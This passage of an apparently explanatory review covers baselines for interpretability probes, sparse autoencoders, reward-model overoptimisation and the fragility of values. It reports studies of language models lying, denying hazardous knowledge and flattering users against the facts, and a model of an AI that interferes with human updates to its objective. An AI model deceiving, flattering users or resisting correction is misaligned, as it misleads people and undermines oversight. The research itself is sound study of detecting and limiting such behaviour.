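Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, try to find out how much a probe can learn by itself. They change the labels and keep the activations, whereas using an untrained network changes only the activations.

Take the task of labelling parts of speech. "Walk" is a verb in "they walk home" and a noun in "a long walk". For the control task, the researchers give each word one random label and use it everywhere, so "walk" might always count as an adjective. Grammar is no help with these labels, and a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with which word. They then calculate

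selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a complex probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, while a simple one scores 96% and 71%. The complex probe has a selectivity of 5 points and the simple one 25. The simple probe's result is better evidence that the activations contain grammatical information, even though its accuracy is a point lower. Similarly, in Hewitt and Liang's experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

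Selectivity assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps with random labels, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe scored 74.5% on the control task and about 94% on the real one. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Activations usually reveal which word the model is processing, and a probe can use this to look up the word's random label. A high control score may therefore reflect the activations as well as the probe.

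Labels for honesty or harm apply to whole texts, which rarely repeat, so giving each word a random label makes little sense as a control. Researchers can instead shuffle the real labels among texts that share an obvious cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. Shuffling labels among states at the same position keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 AUC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

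For a probe that detects deception, the same design would shuffle labels within each topic. If most lies in the dataset were about money, the control probe could still learn that pattern, so only the amount by which the real probe outperformed the control would count as evidence about deception.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Researchers choose the property a probe is trained to detect, while sparse autoencoders, such as the one Movva and colleagues used on chatbot responses, learn features that no one specified in advance. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders on a language model's activations, and often judge the resulting features by whether another language model can describe what activates them.

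Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on the network having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights of the same average size and spread. A large Llama model then wrote a description of each feature from examples and used it to judge which highlighted words activated the feature.

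In many settings, the features of random networks were about as easy to describe as those of trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. A random network keeps different words distinguishable, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one word, and such a feature is very easy to describe. In a third set of networks, the researchers removed this distinction by replacing each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

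Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks with another measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those features represent more abstract ideas, while features in random networks mostly kept responding to one word or a few. A feature that responds to threats however they are worded would therefore be much better evidence of learning than one that responds only to the word "threat", even if both are equally easy to describe.

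A follow-up study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), used a trained language model but randomised parts of the autoencoder. It worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. A standard autoencoder learns both what activates each feature and the direction that feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The researchers fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest.

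| What stayed random | Activation variance explained | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Each feature's direction | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| What activates each feature | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The columns use different autoencoder types and settings, so numbers can be compared only within a column. Concepts included a text's sentiment and programming language. Guessing would score 0.50. Editing means changing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

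Using random directions did not make the autoencoder worse at predicting concepts. It had 73,728 features, so some were bound to correlate with any given concept, and the test picks the best one. But autoencoders with random parts were much worse at rebuilding activations and somewhat worse at editing facts, so those tests do detect some of what training adds.

Korznikov and colleagues report closer results for a third version, in which directions started at random and could move only a limited distance. It scored 0.87 for ease of description and 0.73 for editing, against 0.90 and 0.72 for full training. Calling this baseline "random" is misleading, because its directions were still trained. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Training could still give it a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at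 right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The near-tie therefore shows that small adjustments are enough, not that learning is unnecessary.

They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Features that are important for values can be rare, since a model may encounter blackmail much less often than punctuation.

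A simple probe on the original activations is also a good baseline for these features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings where probes on autoencoder features had seemed to help, the advantage disappeared when they were compared with stronger baselines.

### Classifiers that read only the text

All these checks vary the network, the labels or the features. Another kind of baseline classifies the text by its words, without using the network.

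The simplest is naive Bayes. For harmful requests, it counts how often each word occurs in harmful and harmless training examples. It then scores a new request by adding up

log (frequency in harmful requests / frequency in harmless requests)

over all its words, plus a constant for how common harmful requests are. It can also count pairs or triples of words, but it has no other information about what a request means.

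*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with naive Bayes, a classifier that here used word counts. When the test and training requests came from the same datasets, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. These datasets were easy enough for naive Bayes that the probes had little room to do better.

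The probes failed on new datasets. Wang and colleagues trained them on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless instructions, then tested them on other collections. The probes correctly classified between 0% and 43% of the new harmful requests, and between 79% and 95% of the new harmless ones. The average of the two rates was 45% to 64%, and guessing would give 50%.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless but keep the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also reworded the requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How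 to kill a Python process".

These results are strong evidence that the probes detected phrasing and vocabulary, but weaker evidence about what the language models represent. In the training data, harmful and harmless requests differed in both style and content, so a probe could learn to separate them by either. The models might still represent harm well in a part of their activations that these probes didn't use. A training set that pairs each harmful request with a harmless one in the same style would give a fairer test.

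Text baselines sometimes perform much worse than probes. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studied four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each model got science questions it could normally answer, after a conversation in which the user shared personal worries and then suggested a wrong answer. To find the sentences that led a model to agree with the user, Duszenko had the model continue its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as an anchor if it changed the share of correct answers by at least 20 percentage points.

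The table compares a probe on the model's activations, a logistic regression on word counts, and a rule that looks for the word "user". Each score is the average of the accuracies on the two classes of sentence, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Probe | Word counts | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | 50.4% |
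| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | 50.3% |

The probe leads by 15 points on Llama, roughly ties on the two Qwen models and trails by almost 9 points on Falcon. With a stricter definition of an anchor, 50 points instead of 20, the probe leads by 5 points on the larger Qwen model and 3 on the smaller.

The word-count classifier uses only vocabulary, and it scored between 72% and 76.7%. Duszenko concludes from the keyword rule's near-chance scores that vocabulary does not explain the probes' success, but one keyword is too weak a baseline to settle the question. A study with only the keyword rule as a baseline would have reported four large wins for probes.

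To explain the Falcon result, Duszenko suggests that the information sits in a part of the model the probe didn't read. Falcon combines standard transformer layers with a different design called Mamba. As evidence, the paper reports that probes on three of Falcon's later layers scored exactly 50%. But one of those is layer 34, and the paper's main results say a probe there scored 79.3% at telling sentences that led to the wrong answer from those that led to the right one. A probe also scores exactly 50% if it gives every sentence the same label, so the training may have failed in those runs. The explanation could still be right, but this evidence for it is weak.

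Even the 15-point lead on Llama doesn't prove that the probe found something absent from the text. Activations at the end of a sentence depend on the whole conversation and its word order, which word counts miss. A language model trained to classify the full conversation would be a stronger baseline. If the probe beat that too, it would be much more likely to have found a state of the model that the text doesn't show.

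### Difference-of-means probes

Most of the probes above have fitted weights, which raises Dawes's question of whether the fitting helps. An equal-weight rule needs the sign of every feature, and nobody can supply that for thousands of unnamed activations. The closest equivalent is the difference-of-means probe. It takes the average activations for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones:

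w = μ(true) − μ(false)

A new statement's score is the dot product of w and the statement's activations. An equal-weight rule uses only the sign of each feature's relation to the outcome, while w also uses its size. Neither accounts for correlations between features.

Ignoring overlap can make a probe less accurate. Suppose one activation is the sum of truth and topic, and another is topic alone. The second has the same average for true and false statements, so the difference of means gives it no weight, and topic remains in the score as noise. Logistic regression can subtract the second activation from the first and recover truth exactly. But if the relationship between the two activations changes in new texts, that subtraction may add errors.

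In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) compared the two methods on medical facts. They paired each of 500 exam questions with a correct and an incorrect answer, and had Claude rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical notes and casual internet language. They trained probes on 400 of the facts in textbook style, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

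On the remaining facts in the same style, logistic regression reached an average AUC of 0.775. In the other three styles, AUC fell by an average of 0.095 for logistic regression and 0.075 for the difference-of-means probe. On clinical notes, the style that differed most from the training data, the unfitted probe beat logistic regression by 0.070, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the layer of each model where logistic regression worked best.

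This is unsurprising given Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 to 20 cases per feature. These probes had 800 statements for thousands of activations, far less than one case per feature. Logistic regression was competitive only because it penalized large weights.

The researchers trained probes on shuffled labels, which gave an average AUC of 0.488. This rules out some technical mistakes, but it doesn't show that the real probes detect medical truth, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every cue, including superficial ones. A probe that relied entirely on the style of the wrong answers would also score at chance when trained on shuffled labels. Tests on other exams are more informative. The logistic probe's AUC fell by 0.12 on one exam. On another it fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60, which suggests that part of what it had learned was specific to how the original exam's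 answers were written.

Mishra and colleagues' other baselines used only the models' outputs. The probe scored 0.06 to 0.11 higher than a measure of how consistently a model gave the same answer, and it beat a measure of the model's uncertainty over each word by more. Another baseline was the probability that the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. The probe beat this by only 0.04 to 0.05 on the two smaller models and roughly tied with it on the two larger ones. Asking the question needs no labelled examples, so the probe offered little extra for the larger models.

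Fitted weights did better on deception. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on examples of lies and honest answers, then tested them on four other kinds of deception. The table shows AUCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, first for an early layer and then a later one. The last column gives a rough ceiling, from probes trained on half of each test's own data after the model was asked whether it had been deceptive.

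| Test | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about being human or an AI | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.44 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Hiding knowledge of a user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.62, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.19 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The average AUC was 0.47 for logistic regression and 0.41 for the difference of means. Both are below chance, so they are weak evidence about which method is better. The first test is more useful because logistic regression worked at both depths. In that test, it clearly outperformed the difference of means.

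On the last test, both probes gave the honest answer the higher deception score more than 80% of the time. Reversing their signs would have produced a good detector, but knowing to do that would have required labelled examples of this kind of lie. When a model denies knowing something dangerous, its activations may resemble those of an ordinary refusal, which would have counted as honest in other contexts. The sign of the feature depended on the dataset, as it did with refusals in the preference data.

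### Probing reward models

Probes can also test whether preference training teaches a reward model about the qualities people value. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of reward models to predict ratings of six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained each probe on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and tested it on about 1,000. For comparison, they ran the same probes on five language models that were not reward models.

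Four of these baselines are chat models, which developers usually train partly on human preferences. The fifth, Gemma-2-2B, is a base model without such training. The comparison therefore mostly measures what reward-model training adds to a chat model, which is only part of what a model learns from preferences.

The best reward model averaged 79.6% on the easier version of the test, which has two labels per quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model it was built on, averaged 75.2%. Most of the other reward models also beat the baselines of similar size, by up to 10 points. Results were less consistent on the harder version, which has three labels. One 13-billion-parameter reward model tied with its chat baseline at 59.8%, and a 2-billion-parameter one scored 44.4%, below Gemma-2-2B's 57.8%.

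An even cruder baseline, always choosing the more common label, would have been useful here. Five of the reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easier version. Two unrelated reward models, UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, have almost the same six scores, but in a different order. Most likely, the probes on these models gave every response the more common label, and some scores in one row of the results are in the wrong columns. If so, always choosing the more common label would average 74.4%, higher than four of the five baseline language models and nearly the same as the fifth.

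Harmlessness is the exception. Always guessing the more common label would be right 54.5% of the time, while the probe scored 90.9% on the best reward model and 80.4% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With about 1,000 test cases, the 10-point difference between the two models is far too large to be chance. Preference training had made harmlessness easier to read from the activations, but the chat model already showed 71% of the reward model's gain over the common label. In the Gemma family, the probe scored 68.7% on the base model, Gemma-2-2B, and 74.0% on the better of two small reward models, so the base model showed 73% of the gain. That reward model may have started from a different version of Gemma, however.

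Much of the information about harm was therefore available before anyone trained a reward model. That fits the finding that reward models inherit values from the models they are built on. But a classifier that counts words might also do well on these responses, so this result doesn't show that the base model had a concept of harm.

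## Why a tie in accuracy can hide a difference in outcomes

Developers mainly use scorers to find or produce high-scoring responses, not to rank existing ones. Two scorers can rank ordinary responses almost equally well and still lead to very different responses when a system optimises for their scores.

### Ten units to spend

In the earlier example, the true weights of four features are 4, 3, 2 and 1. If an optimiser divides ten units of effort among these features to get the highest total from a scorer, the result depends on how much each extra unit adds to that total.

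With constant returns, every unit raises a feature by the same amount. The best plan spends all ten units on the first feature and is worth 40. An equal-weight scorer gives every plan the same total, so an optimiser using it may choose a plan worth anywhere from 10 to 40.

With square-root returns, a feature's level is the square root of the units spent on it, so the first unit adds more than the second. The best plan is now to spend in proportion to the squares of the weights (5.3, 3.0, 1.3 and 0.3 units), which is worth 17.3. An equal-weight optimiser spends 2.5 units on each feature and gets 15.8, or 91% of the best value. This equals the correlation of 0.91 between equal and true weights because both figures come from the same formula.

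Returns can also fall so steeply that nothing makes up for a missing feature. Suppose the levels are logarithms of the units spent. A weighted sum of logarithms ranks plans in the same order as this product:

value = (x₁⁴ × x₂³ × x₃² × x₄)^(1/10)

Here x₁ to x₄ are the units spent on each feature. The value is zero if any feature gets nothing.

The table shows the share of the best value that each scorer's optimiser achieves. The accuracies are for the earlier case with noisy labels and features that correlate at 0.5.

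| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Constant returns | Square-root returns | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 72.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal weights | 72.0% | 25–100% | 91% | 90% |
| Equal weights, least important feature missing | 72.2% | 50–100% | 95% | 0% |
| Equal weights, most important feature missing | 70.2% | 25–75% | 63% | 0% |
| Equal weights, most important feature has the wrong sign | 64.6% | 25–75% | 63% | 0% |

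Leaving out the most important feature lowers the equal-weight rule's accuracy by only 1.8 points, which a test with 1,000 pairs could easily miss, but it lowers the outcome with square-root returns from 91% to 63%. Leaving out the least important feature slightly improves accuracy, because equal weights had given that feature too much influence. The outcome also improves with square-root returns, but it falls to zero when the features multiply.

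Accuracy hardly changes when a scorer omits one feature, because the features tend to rise together in ordinary cases and the others still capture much of the missing information. An optimiser breaks this correlation by shifting effort from the omitted feature to the ones the scorer measures.

### Omitted features in general

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. A robot keeps increasing a proxy, which is a score based on only some of the attributes.

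If the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be a disaster, since the gains elsewhere might be worth more. The main theorem says when they are not. Optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level if two conditions hold:

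1. Changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Falling returns are the usual reason, because each further gain in one attribute is then worth less than what it costs in the others.
2. At least one missing attribute can fall low enough to do that much damage.

The budget example shows why both conditions are necessary. Constant returns break the first, so an optimiser can ignore a minor feature without losing anything. Logarithmic returns satisfy both, but square-root returns satisfy only the first, because a feature can't fall below zero and the loss stops at 37%.

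Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the community's well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. Total utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, as it does for any other choice of two attributes. The loss is limited in this example too. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20, with 5 for each. Putting everything into two attributes gives a total of 14.1, with 7.1 for each.

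The theorem applies to models that leave out attributes people care about, not to models that merely weight them wrongly. It therefore covers a neural network that has missed one of these attributes, but not an equal-weight rule that includes them all. By the theorem, the choice between a learned model and a crude rule depends on which leaves out less, not on which was learned.

### Optimising harder

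The experiments with a "gold" reward model mentioned earlier come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the models trained to imitate it had between 3 million and 3 billion.

For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants for each reward model. Gao and colleagues found the formula using batches of up to 1,000 responses and then confirmed it with batches of up to 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls after that. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the last d, so the decline is slower.

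α matters most at first, and β matters more as optimisation continues. Suppose two scorers both have an α of 1, but the first has a β of 0.1 and the second 0.2. If each scorer picks the best of 6 responses, the gain is about 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second. If each picks the best of 22,000, the gains are 2.1 and 1.2. A developer who compared the scorers only on small batches would see little difference.

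The errors behind this decline in the gold score must be more than simple noise. They may, for example, be concentrated among the highest-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher score always raises true quality on average, though by less than it would without noise. In that case, two scorers with the same accuracy would also lead to the same outcomes.

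Gao and colleagues also guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data, and they found some weak evidence for this. But their reward models all shared an architecture and a source of labels, so they may have made similar mistakes. A list of features and a neural network are less likely to share mistakes. In Go and colleagues' experiment on Reddit comments, the two nearly tied on win rate but behaved very differently as the batches grew.

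Some methods train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too. It also reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits the results well when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

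*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of preference data to the picture. It finds that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence allowed. The paper derives this from a simplified model and tests it with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that drifting further from the starting model stops helping once K exceeds about log M, and that more data raises this limit very slowly. Where data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

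In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues studied whether a low enough error rules out bad outcomes. They measured outcomes by regret, which is how far the result of optimisation falls short of the best achievable. They proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can achieve that error and still lead to high regret. Penalising the chatbot for drifting from its starting point does not remove the problem in general. The earlier three-response example works this way because the reward model's serious mistake concerns a response that appears only 2% of the time.

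### Accurate rewards that train slowly

An accurate reward can also train a chatbot too slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward gives nearly the same score to all the responses a chatbot is likely to write. Suppose the likely responses score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the correct order, and only very unlikely ones score much lower. The ranking is perfect, but the likely scores are so close that the chatbot improves slowly. Another reward might rank many pairs wrongly but give one good response a much higher score than the rest, and the chatbot would improve quickly.

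Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure the variance of the reward over the chatbot's own responses, which matters for outcomes.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters on each of seven rewards. One was the "true" reward, which was again a large reward model. Another was a copy of it with the same ranking but less variance. The other five were reward models trained on different mixtures of data. The table shows how properties of the seven rewards correlated with the increase in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

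| Property of the reward | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the chatbot's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses from a standard dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The two negative correlations come from only seven rewards, so they could easily be chance, and the flattened reward was built to make accuracy look uninformative. The results still support the theory, because the flattened reward ranked every pair correctly but trained the chatbot more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first few passes, some of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward.

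The advantage was temporary. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell, so accuracy still matters. The data used to measure it matters too. The reward model trained only on the standard dataset correctly judged 76% of pairs from that dataset but 59% of pairs written by the chatbot. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy worked poorly for training and tended to cause over-optimisation.

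None of this applies to best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice there. Whether two scorers are equally useful can therefore depend on the optimisation method. It can also depend on the chatbot. When Razin and colleagues trained several chatbots on four public reward models, different chatbots improved most with different reward models.

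The crude scorer could do better in such a comparison. Singhal and colleagues' reward models predicted preferences much better than length did, yet chatbots trained with length as the reward were just as good as those trained with the reward models.

### Signs that behaviour can't reveal

In the most extreme case, two scorers predict every choice equally well but recommend opposite things. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee. The usual explanation is that they like tea better and choose what they like, but the choice is equally consistent with liking coffee better and always choosing what they like least.

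Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this point formally in 2018. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions). Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged. They also showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

The Bradley–Terry formula has the same ambiguity. It can be written with an extra factor b, which measures how reliably people choose the option they value more:

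P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (r(A) − r(B))))

Changing the sign of b and of every score gives the same probabilities. The two versions therefore have the same accuracy on any set of preference pairs, but optimising one leads to the best response and optimising the other leads to the worst. Developers avoid this problem by assuming that b is positive, which comes from outside the data, like the signs that Dawes's experts supplied.

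People may choose what they like least in particular situations, though hardly anyone thinks they always do. This is a practical problem because we can't tell from their choices alone what they value. Someone who chooses a flattering answer, for example, may value flattery or may be making a mistake they would regret.

### A sign that depends on the context

Flattery is a useful test because people usually treat agreement with the user as a single feature that always affects preference in the same direction. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement was among the strongest predictors of human choices. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at when people prefer it.

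A language model labelled each claim a user made, for example as valid, invalid or contested, and rated how strongly each response agreed with that claim. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more than the other, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
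| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morality or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morality or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

On invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred agreement, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred responses that agreed less. A rule that always rewards agreement, or always penalizes it, can't match both groups. A reward model trained on text could in principle learn the difference, if it can detect which claims are invalid and which group is judging.

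The evidence that the preference varies is stronger than the evidence that its sign changes. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 pairs. In a category near that minimum, the standard error for Community Alignment would be about 5 points, so the small negative gaps could be due to chance. The 26-point difference between the two datasets would still be almost three standard errors. Every category shown for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena has a positive gap, so always assuming a positive sign would lose little accuracy on either dataset.

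A scorer can lose little accuracy and still be unsafe to optimise. For example, a scorer that rewards agreement is mostly right when the user's claims are valid, but optimising for its score will also increase agreement when the user is wrong. On Chatbot Arena, a more accurate scorer would have the same effect, because users there chose agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a modest effect of this kind. They selected values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour flattery. They wrote some grading instructions that emphasised these values and others that played them down, then trained copies of a small Llama model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with instructions emphasising these values agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than the others.

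Preference data may not be the main source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that before preference training, three open models already showed at least 92% as much flattery as they did afterward.

### Is value fragile?

People have long disagreed about how much a small mistake in a description of human values would matter. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future not shaped by detailed human values would contain "almost nothing of worth".

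Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind might have nearly every human value but lack the wish to avoid repetition. It could then find a single excellent experience and repeat it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not real discoveries or real friends. Yudkowsky claims that for more than one human value, omitting that value alone would be fatal, though he does not claim this of every value.

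Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questioned the fragility argument in her 2019 essay "But exactly how complex and fragile?" She noted that the usual examples leave out a value entirely, as a written description of a face might leave out the nostrils. Machine learning tends instead to produce faces that are slightly wrong but still look like faces, and it might learn values in the same way. She also argued that the fragility argument assumes an AI that takes over quickly and keeps its first set of values forever. If people can keep correcting AI systems, the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than the systems gain influence.

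Yudkowsky's conclusion assumes that nothing else can replace the omitted feature. This is true in the product column of the budget example, where omitting even the least important feature destroys all the value. With square-root returns, omitting the most important feature still leaves 63%. His conclusion also assumes that the omitted feature disappears in practice, but useful things can be by-products. A reader made this objection to another essay, *On the fragility of values*, pointing out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it.

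Grace's more hopeful view holds only if the learned model includes every important feature at least roughly and returns diminish. With constant returns, an optimiser may put everything into one feature, and wrong weights alone can lose three quarters of the value. With diminishing returns, the optimiser spreads its effort, and equal weights keep about 90% of the value. Diminishing returns therefore support both the hopeful view and the opposing one, because wrong weights lose little value but omitted features lose a lot. *On the fragility of values* similarly concludes that values are fairly robust once all of them are included, and that the fragile step is defining them.

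The comparison with faces has a weakness, because a program that generates faces produces typical ones, while an optimiser looks for extremes. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, without requiring it to be realistic, they often get patterns that look like noise to people. Grace's analogy is therefore more reassuring about systems that stay close to ordinary behaviour than about ones that search widely for the highest score. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) begins its outline of the case for AI risk with the premise that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed.

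How returns behave for human values as a whole is partly a moral question. *no easy eutopia*, an essay about the best possible futures, treats the value of the future as a product of many factors and argues that, on most plausible moral views, a near-best future must meet demanding requirements. If ten factors each reach 90% of their best level, the product is 35% of the best possible value. That is a large loss but leaves much more than nothing, so this view is compatible with a milder form of fragility than Yudkowsky's.

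Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives some support to Grace's point about correction. In the model, a person can regularly update the proxy to contain the attributes that currently matter most. Each round improves the person's situation, provided that the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates. If the robot can also hold every other attribute fixed, a proxy with two attributes at a time is enough to reach the best possible outcome. But if the robot might destroy things people value for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

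## How to design a test that separates a learned model from a crude rule

A fair test of a learned model against a crude rule has to measure how well each predicts people's choices and what happens when a system optimises for the scores each one gives.

### State the claim and fix the baseline

Researchers should say which claim they are testing before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick whichever claim the results happen to support. Ordinary preference pairs are enough to test whether a model predicts people's choices. To test whether it represents their reasons, researchers need pairs in which those reasons conflict with the cues that usually accompany them. To test whether it is safe to use as an optimisation target, they need to optimise against it.

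Researchers should write down the baseline's features and signs before looking at the test labels, because choosing a sign from those labels is a coarse way of fitting a weight. If someone tries 20 useless features on 1,000 pairs and keeps the best one, with whichever sign works better, it will score more than 53% on average, although its true accuracy is 50%. If the signs come from separate training data, the learned model should have the same data.

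### Measure the ceiling with repeated judgements

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts agreement between annotators on HH-RLHF at about 63%. That figure alone is consistent with a wide range of ceilings on a model's accuracy. If every pair of responses splits people in the same proportion, p to 1 − p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 63% when p is 75.5%, so the ceiling is 75.5%. But if everyone agrees on 26% of pairs and the rest are coin tosses, the ceiling is only 63%. Collecting several judgements of each pair would show which case is closer to the truth.

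Reward models score about 72% on this dataset, which suggests a ceiling near the top of the range. Oprea and Bâra reported 83%, which is above the range. Their test pairs may have been less contested, but the high score is another reason to wait until someone repeats their result.

The ceiling also depends on what people are judging. In MultiPref, a dataset with several judgements of each pair of responses, Wang, He and colleagues found that people took opposite sides on overall preference in 45.6% of pairs. Judgements of harmlessness were fully consistent for 87.1% of examples.

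Asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement comes from that person's own inconsistency. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in the existing PRISM data where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of those cases.

They also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. For requests with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

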